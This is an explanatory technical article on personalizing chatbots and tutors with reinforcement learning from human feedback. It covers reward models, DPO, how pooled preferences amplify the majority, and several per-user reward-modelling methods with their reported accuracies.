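# Personalizing chatbots and tutors with reinforcement learning from human feedback

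## How RLHF works, and why one reward model cannot fit every user

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and developers still use it to shape how chatbots answer. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Standard RLHF pools everyone's judgments and produces one chatbot for all users. Personalized RLHF keeps track of who made each judgment, so that training can serve a particular user, such as a reader who wants two-sentence answers or a student who wants a hint before seeing the solution.

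The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one of several stages in "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The model learns to respond to questions from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics, improves its performance on those problems. RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, and sensible people can have different preferences about these qualities.

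### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that most later work follows. The OpenAI researchers started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often ignored what the user had asked for. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts (the text a user types), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model served as the reference model for the rest of the training.

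The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, so ranking nine answers produces 36 of them. Most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

From these comparisons the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model connects the numbers to people's choices:

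P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would change no prediction. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from an older model of consumer and travel choices, in which a person perceives each option's true value plus random noise and picks whichever looks better at that moment. The formula therefore allows people to be inconsistent, but it still assumes one set of true values behind all the choices. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)).

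In the last step the chatbot writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the chatbot's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model under training the policy, written π, because it is in effect a rule for choosing an answer y to a prompt x. Maximising the score alone would go wrong. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those people judged, and a policy that wanders far from them can collect high scores for poor text. So the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

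maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. When β is small, a slightly higher score makes an answer much more likely.

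Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same destination with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took the solution above and turned it around, so that it expresses the score through the policy: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses nothing but the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that the developer can apply to the chatbot directly:

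−log sigmoid(β log[π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser) / π_ref(loser)])

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. It needs no separate reward model, and the chatbot doesn't have to generate answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the older procedure at controlling sentiment, summarization and dialogue. Like the older procedure, it assumes that all users share a single set of values.

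Pooling preferences works fairly well for many purposes. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the answers of InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. Contractors who had supplied no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Some preferences are evidently shared by nearly everyone, such as wanting the model to do what it was asked. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that nobody can train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once.

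### What happens when users disagree

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with two groups of users, one that likes detailed answers and one that likes concise ones. As an invented example, suppose 60% of users like concise answers, 40% like detailed ones, and each user picks the kind they like 90% of the time.

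| | Share of users | Chance of picking the concise answer | Score gap, concise minus detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like concise answers | 60% | 90% | +2.2 |
| Users who like detailed answers | 40% | 10% | −2.2 |
| Pooled data | 100% | 58% | +0.32 |

The pooled 58% is 0.6 × 0.9 plus 0.4 × 0.1, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.32 in the Bradley-Terry formula. No user has that gap. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward model as the utility function of a "mythical" user. In this example, the mythical user is nearly indifferent between the two answers, while every real user has a strong preference. When used to predict which answer a person will pick, the pooled model always predicts "concise". That is right 90% of the time for the majority and 10% for the minority, or 58% overall. A model given each user's group would be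 right 90% of the time for both groups.

Training the policy makes this worse by amplifying the majority's preference. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that when a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, the trained policy gives that answer a probability proportional to its original probability times p^(1/β). Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. With β at 0.1, an 80% majority turns into 99.9999% of the output. For the 58% majority in the example, and a reference model that originally gave each kind of answer half the time, the trained chatbot gives concise answers about 96% of the time, so users who like detail get it in about one answer out of 26.

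The result also depends on how often the reference model gave concise answers before training. If it had given them only 10% of the time, the same training would have raised that to about 74%. When the reference model almost never gives one of the answers, the penalty can keep that answer rare, whatever people prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse and reports it in experiments on two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

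A developer could try to fix this by making the output more varied. Slocum and colleagues split the drift penalty into two parts, which lets a developer bring the policy's probabilities closer to the population's preferences. That may be the right goal for a contested political question, but it does little for a user who likes detail. A chatbot that gave concise answers 58% of the time, at random, would match the pooled data perfectly, but it would give users their favourite kind of answer only 52% of the time on average, against 60% for a chatbot that was always concise. Varying the answers without knowing what each user prefers spreads the unwanted answers across all users. With a separate score for each user, and gaps of 2.2 in favour of the kind of answer that user prefers, the same training would give practically everyone their favourite.

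Disagreement in the data may, however, be noise. The same 58% would appear if all users leaned slightly towards concise answers and chose almost at random, and a single reward model would then be correct. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in a widely used dataset from Anthropic, and that much of this is probably random error, in which case favouring the majority reduces the noise. Repeated judgments are needed to distinguish noise from real differences between users, because pooled comparisons can look the same in both cases. In the two-group population, a user who judges the same pair twice, independently, gives the same verdict 82% of the time, while two users picked at random agree 51% of the time. If everyone merely leaned towards concise answers, both figures would be 51%. The data must therefore show who made each judgment and include several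 judgments from the same person. Poddar and colleagues note that their personalized reward model requires nothing else beyond ordinary RLHF data.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that a reward model trained without this information ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. They give the example of a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient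 for most users, but poorer students lose information they need.

That example depends on how much people care, which a vote count measures poorly. If the 60% instead pick concise answers 85% of the time, and the 40% pick detailed ones 99% of the time, the pooled data still favour concise answers, by 51.4% to 48.6%. But the score gap between the two styles is now 4.6 for the minority and 1.7 for the majority. If score gaps measure strength of preference across people, which is a large assumption, detailed answers would give higher average satisfaction. Gölz and colleagues studied this loss in general, as the ratio of the best average satisfaction any policy could achieve to what the trained policy achieves. When each user supplies one anonymous comparison, every method loses some satisfaction in the worst case. The worst case is much more severe for RLHF and DPO, because once the limit on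 drift applies, the ratio can grow exponentially with how closely people's choices follow their preferences. These bounds describe contrived populations and do not measure how badly deployed chatbots serve anyone.

### What there is to personalize

Per-user training can sensibly change aspects of a reply for which there are several good options. Length is the simplest. Tone is another: Lambert contrasts a brisk reply to someone panicking about a presentation ("stop overthinking it") with a warmer one that offers much the same advice. In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) adds expertise, since an engineer repairing live software and a beginner learning to program need different explanations of the same code. Training can also change whether the chatbot solves a problem, asks a question back or works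 through it with the user. It should not change facts. Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should know of a misconception that half the population holds without asserting it in half of its answers, and this applies even when the user believes the misconception.

Much of what companies sell as personalization relies on stored notes about the user instead of further training. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the commercial systems with memory that persists across sessions. Such a memory might record that a user is fifteen and has a chemistry exam in May. The system adds the note to the prompt, but the model's weights still reflect the pooled preferences used to train it. The note also doesn't specify whether this student does better with hints or with worked examples. A written instruction such as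 "keep it short" does state a preference, but users must know what they want and be able to put it into words, whereas RLHF infers the preference from their judgments.

These approaches overlap in practice. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of technique, namely prompting, retrieval of stored material and training on preferences, but a system can also learn a preference from ratings and then write it into the prompt as a persona, a short description of what the user likes. Gârbacea regards prompts and training as complementary because prompts suit the immediate context, while training suits stable preferences and can change behaviour more deeply. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) cited the tedium of explaining one's preferences again in every session as a motivation for *PersonalLLM*, a benchmark that uses simulated users.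 Persistent memory has since removed part of that burden, so per-user training now has to improve on a chatbot that already remembers what users have told it.

### Where the training signal comes from

Any such training needs evidence about the individual. Explicit feedback is a judgment that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up or down, a star rating, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. A side-by-side choice fits the Bradley-Terry formula directly, but a lone thumbs up needs a different loss function because there is no losing answer. Implicit feedback is what a developer can infer from what the user says or does next, such as repeating the question, correcting the answer or closing the page. (A user who corrects a chatbot is usually trying to get a better answer, not to grade the last one, although Gârbacea counts corrections as explicit.) Implicit feedback takes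 no extra effort from the user, but it is harder to interpret because people close a page both when they have found what they wanted and when they have given up.

Measured outcomes, such as a test score or success on the next exercise without help, are a separate signal. They show whether an answer helped the user, regardless of what the user thought of it. But outcomes arrive late, and one score may reflect dozens of exchanges as well as everything the student did elsewhere.

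Tutors are harder to personalize than chatbots because the responses a student likes may not be the ones that help the student learn. A student may give the highest rating to a tutor that simply gives the solution, and training on those ratings would teach the tutor to give it sooner.

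## Reward models that predict one user's preferences

A per-user reward model can give the same answer a high score for one user and a low score for another. Its score is written r(x, y, u) instead of r(x, y), where u is what the developer knows about the user. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same but uses one user's scores. Designs differ mainly in what u is: a set of weights, a hidden vector, a paragraph of text, or the user's past comparisons.

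Researchers judge these models by accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the user chose. Random guessing is right 50% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is below 100% because people are inconsistent; in the earlier two-group example, it was 90%.

### A separate model for each user

The most direct design is to train a new reward model for each user on that user's comparisons alone. This fails because one user provides too little data. A reward model has millions or billions of weights, and very many settings of those weights will reproduce a handful of choices. Suppose a user has made six comparisons, and the answers differ in a thousand ways unrelated to the user's taste, such as whether they open with "Sure". About 16 of those features (1,000 / 2^6) will favour the chosen answer all six times by chance. The model can't distinguish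 these coincidences from the real reason for the user's choices, so it overfits.

Most real users supply little data about their preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to various language models and choose between their answers. The 1,287 users kept for the study had about six conversations each. In one experiment, users shared most of the reward model, and only a few weights were trained separately for each person. Accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 64.4% for a single reward model trained on everybody's comparisons with no personalization. More successful designs learn most of what they need from other users and use an individual's comparisons only to work out how that person differs.

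### Variational preference learning

Much of this work builds on variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024. VPL stores what it infers about a user in a hidden vector z, a list of unlabeled numbers. A frozen language model turns each of the user's past prompts and answers into numbers, and an encoder combines these with the record of which answers the user preferred to estimate z. The estimate is a bell curve for each entry of z, with a mean and a variance that measures the encoder's uncertainty. The reward model then takes a new answer and a z drawn from those curves, and returns a reward, r(answer, z). VPL can estimate z for a new user from their answers to between two and eight comparison questions, without retraining.

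Nobody can tell the model the right z for each training user, so it has to find one that explains that user's choices. Calculating the probability of those choices exactly would mean averaging over every possible z, which is too expensive. VPL instead maximises a quantity that can never exceed the log of that probability:

maximise: average of log sigmoid(r(winner, z) − r(loser, z)) − β × KL(q(z | user's comparisons), p(z))

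Here q is the encoder's estimate for this user, z is a draw from it, and p(z) is a standard bell curve that is the same for everybody. The first term increases as the model predicts the user's choices better. The KL term is a penalty for moving this user's z away from the common curve, so the encoder gains by recording something about the user only when it improves predictions enough to cover the cost. (This β is separate from the one that limits how far a chatbot drifts from its reference model.)

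The same vector can steer a policy. During training, the developer draws values of z at random from p(z), and the policy π(y | x, z) learns to produce outputs that r(y, z) scores highly for each value. The encoder then estimates z from a new user's comparisons, so one network behaves differently for different people. However, comparisons don't fix the scale of the scores, and users with large scores can dominate the training. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to the others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1. They tested these policies only in simulated control tasks, such as guiding an agent through a maze to the goal each user preferred. For language, they trained reward models but no chatbot. P-RLHF, from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, trains a user model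 and the chatbot together.

To test the language reward models, Poddar and colleagues simulated users from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 rated on several qualities. In the UF-P-2 dataset, one type of user always prefers the more helpful answer and the other prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds users who judge answers by truthfulness and users who judge them by how well they follow instructions. With GPT-2 as the underlying language model, VPL predicted users' preferences correctly 74.8% of the time on UF-P-2, against 49.8% for a single shared reward model. On UF-P-4 the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. VPL still beat the shared model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the users' choices at test time.

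The conditions of these tests favoured personalization. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all the simulated users agreed, which left a shared model with little to learn. With two types of user, the encoder also only needs to work out which type it is dealing with. Poddar and colleagues name the lack of realistic data from diverse users as a key limitation.

### When the model ignores the hidden vector

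Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often learns to ignore z. Early in training, noisy comparisons make z unreliable, and the reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and answers alone. Once the model stops relying on z, any information in z incurs the KL penalty without improving its predictions. The encoder then drifts towards giving every user the same standard bell curve, which brings the penalty to zero and leaves a single shared reward model that doesn't use z. Machine-learning researchers call this posterior collapse and had already seen it in other models with hidden vectors.

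Kim and Kim measured it by counting "active units", the entries of z whose means vary noticeably from user to user. On UF-P-4, VPL had none at any of the three values of β they tried, with language models of either 3 billion or 8 billion parameters, and its accuracy was about 57%, the same as a shared model's. On UF-P-2, the vector did vary between users but barely helped to predict their choices. With β at the value Kim and Kim used for their main comparison, around 90% of the entries were active, yet VPL's accuracy with the smaller language model was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the shared model.

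Their remedy came from an experiment with imaginary opposites. They took a user's comparisons and swapped the winner and loser in every pair, which describes someone with exactly the reverse preferences. When VPL was working, the encoder's means for the two users had opposite signs, while the variances stayed about the same. When it had collapsed, the encoder returned practically the same output for both. Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) makes the healthy pattern part of the training, through an extra loss:

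½ × (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ × (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

The vector μ contains the means, ℓ contains the logarithms of the variances, and η sets the relative weight of the two parts of the loss. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss is zero when the swap reverses the direction of μ and leaves the direction of ℓ unchanged.

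SPL also transforms the single bell curve into a more complicated shape, which can represent several kinds of user. The transformation handles information that reverses under the swap separately from information that doesn't, to disturb the mirror pattern less. Finally, z rescales the numbers that represent each answer, and has less influence when it carries little information about the user.

With these changes, accuracy on UF-P-4 rose to 61.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.2% for the larger one, four to five points above a shared model. On UF-P-2 the gain was only about one point. The components depend on each other. On UF-P-4, the more flexible shape alone reached 59.1% accuracy with 11% of entries active, and adding the swap loss raised accuracy to 62.1% and the share of active entries to 94%. SPL also performed well when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the preferences. It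 still relies on users judging up to eight pairs, which Kim and Kim acknowledge may be burdensome.

Their result for VPL on UF-P-2 is far below the 74.8% that Poddar and colleagues reported, but the two tests weren't equivalent. If two users disagree on every pair and both judge all of them, a shared model must score exactly 50%, which is close to what Poddar and colleagues found. If a shared model scores 62%, the users probably agree on many of the pairs. VPL's gain over a shared model on the same data is a better comparison, but the two papers conflict there too. Poddar and colleagues found a gain of 25 points, while the other paper found practically none.

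### A written summary of the user

A hidden vector compresses a user's history into numbers unlike anything in the language model's original training data. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector with text. In its method, PLUS, a language model reads the user's past conversations, with or without ratings, and writes a short summary. The reward model reads this summary with each new answer and scores the answer. An invented example of a summary is "wants short, direct answers with one worked example, and dislikes reassurance".

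There is no correct summary for the summarizer to imitate, so Nam and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning. After it finishes a summary z, it receives the reward

log sigmoid(r(winner | z) − r(loser | z))

which is the log of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's actual choice. A summary that leaves the reward model guessing at 50% earns −0.69, and one that lets it predict the choice with 90% confidence earns −0.11. The researchers then hold the summarizer fixed, train the reward model on the new summaries, and alternate between the two. An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), rewarded summaries when a frozen language model could use them to predict the user's next activity. In PLUS the predictor learns as well, so it can get better at using the kind of summary it receives.

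Training the summarizer matters because a language model otherwise tends to summarize what the user talked about. A note that someone asked about tax returns is of little use when they ask about gardening. Nam and colleagues found that even GPT-4's summaries often missed the details that predict preferences. When the topic changed, giving the reward model the whole conversation history also worked less well than giving it a summary from a trained summarizer.

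The reward models and summarizers were small, between 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. PLUS was 11% to 77% more accurate than a shared reward model, depending on the dataset. These must be relative gains, since random guessing already scores 50%. With new users and topics, it was 25% better than the best earlier personalized method. Most of the benchmarks used simulated users, including a toy one in which half the users like to talk about dogs and half about cats. PRISM was the exception, with 1,500 real participants from 75 countries. Nam and colleagues trained on the 1,000 who completed all six conversations and a survey of their preferences, and tested on held-out topics and people.

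Researchers can also put a summary in the prompt of a chatbot they cannot retrain, such as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's answers with PLUS summaries had a 72% win rate against its default answers. A VPL vector would be useless in the prompt because GPT-4o was not trained to use such vectors.

### A fresh assessment for each request

People's preferences vary with the situation. Someone may want brief answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation, and a single fixed summary of their preferences handles this poorly. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that infers the relevant preferences for each request. It uses the request, a sample of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated to write a persona suited to the situation and a list of weighted criteria, then scores each answer on those criteria. The criteria might include sensitivity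 and depth for feedback on a poem, or clear structure for a recipe.

Training has three stages. The model first learns to imitate assessments that OpenAI's o3 model wrote and the researchers filtered for quality. It then goes through reinforcement learning with two rewards. One depends on whether the model gave the higher score to the answer the user chose. The other, with half the weight, comes from an LLM judge that checks how well the written criteria cover preferences the user had stated. The model doesn't see those statements, so it must learn to infer the preferences from past choices. In the last stage, the researchers gradually add more difficult pairs of answers and reward only correct predictions.

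Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version on real people's choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. On the Arena data, it predicted the user's choice correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 67.2% for a shared reward model, with standard errors of about two points. On PRISM, it was correct 65.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the shared model. Both datasets were filtered to keep users whose choices are hard to predict and depend heavily on the person, so the gains on ordinary conversations could well be smaller.

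More computation improved the predictions. The model can write 16 assessments for the same user and average the scores, which reduces the effect of mistaken guesses about what the person wants. Zhang and colleagues also sorted inferred preferences into 50 clusters and had the model score the answers again from the point of view of similar users, or neighbours. With 16 assessments for the user and 8 for neighbours, accuracy rose to 75.9% on the Arena data and 68.1% on PRISM. Relying more on neighbours made the predictions worse. Scores from 8 neighbours alone were right only 57.7% of the time on PRISM, well below the shared model, and mixing 16 neighbours with 16 of the user's own assessments did worse than a single assessment without neighbours. The best setting also requires the model to write 24 assessments for each score, which takes a lot of computation when a chatbot in training produces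 thousands of answers.

### Starting weights that adapt quickly

Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), the method that Cai and colleagues proposed, returns to giving each user some weights but keeps them very few. It writes a user's reward as a weighted sum of scoring functions that all users share, an idea it takes from earlier work on reward factorization:

r_user(x, y) = w₁ φ₁(x, y) + w₂ φ₂(x, y)

The main experiments use two functions, so each user adds only two weights. A few comparisons can still pull these weights in the wrong direction. MRM therefore also learns the best starting weights, so that one small correction improves its predictions for a user substantially.

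It learns them by rehearsing the arrival of new users. For each training user, the method sets aside 10% of the comparisons and uses them to adjust the starting weights by one step, in the direction that best explains those choices. It then checks the adjusted weights on the other 90%. If they predict badly, training changes the starting weights and the shared functions so that the same kind of step would have worked better. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. A real new user then goes through the same single step:

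w_user = w_start − α × (gradient of the loss on this user's comparisons)

The constant α sets the size of the step. During training, MRM also gives more weight to prediction errors for users who remain hard to predict after the adjustment.

Cai and colleagues tested MRM entirely on real people's judgments. On PRISM it was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a shared reward model, and its accuracy was almost the same for people it had trained on and people it hadn't. In their other dataset, Reddit TL;DR, only 40 annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, but each made thousands of judgments. The researchers used 100 judgments per person for training and 50 to adapt to each new person. MRM was right 69.6% of the time on this dataset, compared with 67.8% for the shared model.

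Part of this small advantage came from the pretrained reward model rather than personalization, because the best version of MRM builds on a newer one than most competing methods do. With the older one, MRM scored 64.9% on PRISM and 68.8% on Reddit, which leaves gains of half a point and one point. That older reward model scored 59.5% on PRISM with no further training, and training a single shared model on the pooled judgments of PRISM users added about five points. For these users, fitting the reward model to the group raised the score far more than fitting it to the individual.

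That average could hide large benefits for unusual users, so Cai and colleagues also looked at the people each method served worst. MRM did better for them than its rivals, but its accuracy for the worst tenth of PRISM users was still only about 38%, lower than guessing. Chance alone could produce a figure this low, so it doesn't establish that MRM learned anyone's preferences wrongly. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test comparisons, the unluckiest tenth would score about 37%.

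### Past comparisons in the prompt

The simplest way to personalize a reward model is to put the user's earlier choices in the prompt, marked "chosen" and "rejected", and train the model to use them when scoring new answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues reported in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) that models trained this way make surprisingly little use of those labels. The researchers reversed labels in the prompt, left the rest of the text unchanged, and kept only cases where the reversal implied that the user would now prefer the other new answer. Of the predictions that had been correct before the reversal, 86% stayed the same and were therefore wrong afterward.

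The models did use the prompt. Adding past comparisons raised one model's accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from 48% to 97%, but on new comparisons it reached only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models found shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had answered before, instead of learning what the choices had in common. A written instruction to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help, and on UF-P-4 it made the models even less responsive to a reversal.

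Their remedy, P-TTT, uses the comparisons to change the model's weights just before it scores an answer, a technique known as test-time training. At one point in the network, each answer corresponds to a list of numbers k that summarizes the prompt and the answer. For each past comparison, P-TTT adjusts a set of temporary weights W:

W_new = W_old + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here η is the size of the adjustment, and v is a direction that the model has learned to associate with higher reward. In the one-layer case that Wang and colleagues analysed, this changes the score of a new answer by an amount proportional to

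sum over past comparisons of (k_chosen − k_rejected) · k_new

The dot product is large when two lists of numbers are similar, so a new answer gains points for resembling answers the user chose and loses them for resembling answers the user rejected. Reversing every label reverses the sign of the whole sum, so this adjustment always depends on the labels. Some predictions still stay the same after a reversal because the final score also includes what the model learned from everyone else. In the experiments, reversing the labels changed 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions, compared with 14% for models that only read the comparisons.

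The adjustment needs no separate training for each user, and the method ran six to ten times as fast as conventional retraining on each user's comparisons. With four past comparisons per user and a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it predicted preferences correctly 75.4% of the time on UF-P-2 and 64.0% on UF-P-4, compared with 49.9% and 58.4% for a shared model. On PersonalLLM, where Wang and colleagues used 120 simulated users with more varied tastes, it scored 61.3%, compared with 48.8% for the shared model. PLUS, which they retrained at the same size, did only slightly better than the shared model on all three datasets.

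Every user in these tests was simulated, and the largest model had 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The failure may not extend to larger models that reason before they score. P-GenRM also reads past choices in its prompt, but it first writes out what they imply about the user, and it predicted real people's choices better than a shared model did. P-TTT's results don't show that chatbots in general can't learn from examples in a prompt.

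### What a user can inspect or correct

The designs also differ in what they let users see and change.

| Design | What stands for the user | What the user could edit |
|---|---|---|
| VPL and SPL | A hidden vector, with 1,024 numbers in Kim and Kim's experiments | Only the comparisons behind it |
| MRM | Two weights on unlabelled scoring functions | Only the comparisons behind them |
| P-TTT | Temporary changes to the model's weights | Only the comparisons behind them |
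| PLUS | A paragraph of text | The paragraph |
| P-GenRM | A persona and criteria, written anew for each request | Past choices and stated preferences |

Suppose a tutor has inferred that a student likes to see the full solution straight away. In a PLUS summary, the student or a teacher could read that sentence and change it to "give a hint first". A hidden vector would spread the same inference over many numbers, and nobody would know which to change. The student could only try to change the vector by judging more pairs of answers. Nam and colleagues count this transparency among the main advantages of text.

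An editable record of a user's choices is useful only if editing it changes the reward model's scores. Wang and colleagues tested models that had a readable record in the prompt, but correcting it usually made no difference. P-TTT's scores change much more often when the comparisons are corrected, even though it stores what it learns in weights that no user could read.

Text summaries can be false, because PLUS rewards a summary for helping the reward model predict choices, whether or not it is true. If people who like terse answers tend to be engineers, "works as an engineer" could earn a high reward in the summary of someone who isn't one. The reward model may also learn to associate one phrase with several preferences, in which case deleting the phrase would change more than the user intended. Developers could check for this much as Wang and colleagues checked the comparisons, by reversing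 one stated preference in a summary and seeing which predictions change.

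## How many ratings personalization needs, and how many users give

P-TTT used four comparisons to learn about a new person, VPL used up to eight, and MRM used 50 in its Reddit experiment. In research, hired annotators or simulated users supply these judgments on request. Real chatbot users are busy with something else, and most rarely use the rating buttons. Researchers have therefore tried to learn more from each judgment.

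### Reward factorization

PReF, short for personalization via reward factorization, is the method of Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. It assumes that people's tastes differ along a small number of shared lines, and writes each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared "base functions", the form that MRM later borrowed:

r_user(x, y) = λ₁ φ₁(x, y) + λ₂ φ₂(x, y) + … = λ · φ(x, y)

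Each base function φ scores an answer on one property, and the weights λ represent how much a user cares about each property. The base functions already exist when a new user arrives, so PReF only has to find that user's weights. The main experiments used six or eight weights per user.

Suppose there are two base functions, brevity and warmth, and a user who likes short answers and slightly dislikes warm ones has the weights (1.5, −0.5). Answer A scores 0.8 higher than answer B on brevity and 0.4 higher on warmth, so the reward gap for this user is 1.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the user has a 73% chance of picking A. For someone with the weights reversed, (−0.5, 1.5), the gap is 0.2 and the chance is 55%.

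PReF learns the base functions from a table of users' choices, so nobody has to pick them by hand. The table has a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, with a 1 where the user preferred the first answer and a 0 where they preferred the second. PReF then fits weights for each row and scores for each column that together reproduce the table as closely as possible. If people who pick the shorter answer in one pair usually do so in other pairs too, a single function can account for all those choices.

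The search is unstable because it has to learn both the weights and the scores, and each depends on the other. Shenfeld and colleagues start with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few underlying patterns, and then adjust the result to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They also penalise large weights, since doubling every weight and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged. They asked GPT-4 to describe how the highest-scoring answers differed from the lowest along each main direction. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match traits the researchers had given their simulated users.

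The table works only if many people judge the same pairs, and few datasets are built that way. PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so their choices don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate PRISM's participants from their survey profiles, and had 50 simulated participants judge each pair. Their other dataset, Attributes, has 84 simulated users, each with two traits such as "concise" and "formal".

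Once the base functions are fixed, finding a new user's weights is ordinary logistic regression. With d for the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer's base scores, PReF solves

maximise: sum over the user's answers of log sigmoid(λ · d) − (β/2) × ‖λ‖²

The last term keeps the weights near zero until there is enough evidence in the answers to move them. This problem has a single best solution, which a computer can find almost instantly.

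PReF's estimate of a user's preferences can still be wrong after one comparison. Suppose the user above is shown A and B first, and picks A. The estimate points in the same direction as the difference between the answers, (0.8, 0.4), and is about (2.6, 1.3) when β is 0.02. It now includes a liking for warmth, because A was both shorter and warmer than B, and one choice can't show which quality the user preferred.

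### Choosing the next question

PReF picks its next question to separate them. It keeps a running record, the matrix H, of how much the past questions have revealed about each combination of weights:

H = sum over past questions of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ + β × I

Here p is the predicted chance that the user picks the first answer, and I is the identity matrix. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.09 for a 90% favourite, so a comparison with a foregone conclusion adds little. The uncertainty of a possible new question, with difference d, is then proportional to

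√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

which is large when d points in a direction that earlier questions have barely explored. In the example, that direction is at right angles to (0.8, 0.4), or about (0.45, −0.89). The next pair should therefore set an answer that is a little shorter and much colder against one that is longer and warmer. The current estimate puts that choice at 50%. The user's true weights put it at 75% in favour of the short, cold answer, so the reply will probably correct the mistake about warmth.

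After a random first question, PReF looks for the pair of responses that would most reduce uncertainty about the user's preferences, and it can use a language model to write responses that differ in the required way. A pair that the user finds hard to choose between may not be informative. If ten earlier choices have already shown that someone doesn't care about formality, that person would be equally likely to pick a formal or an informal response, but asking again would add very little information.

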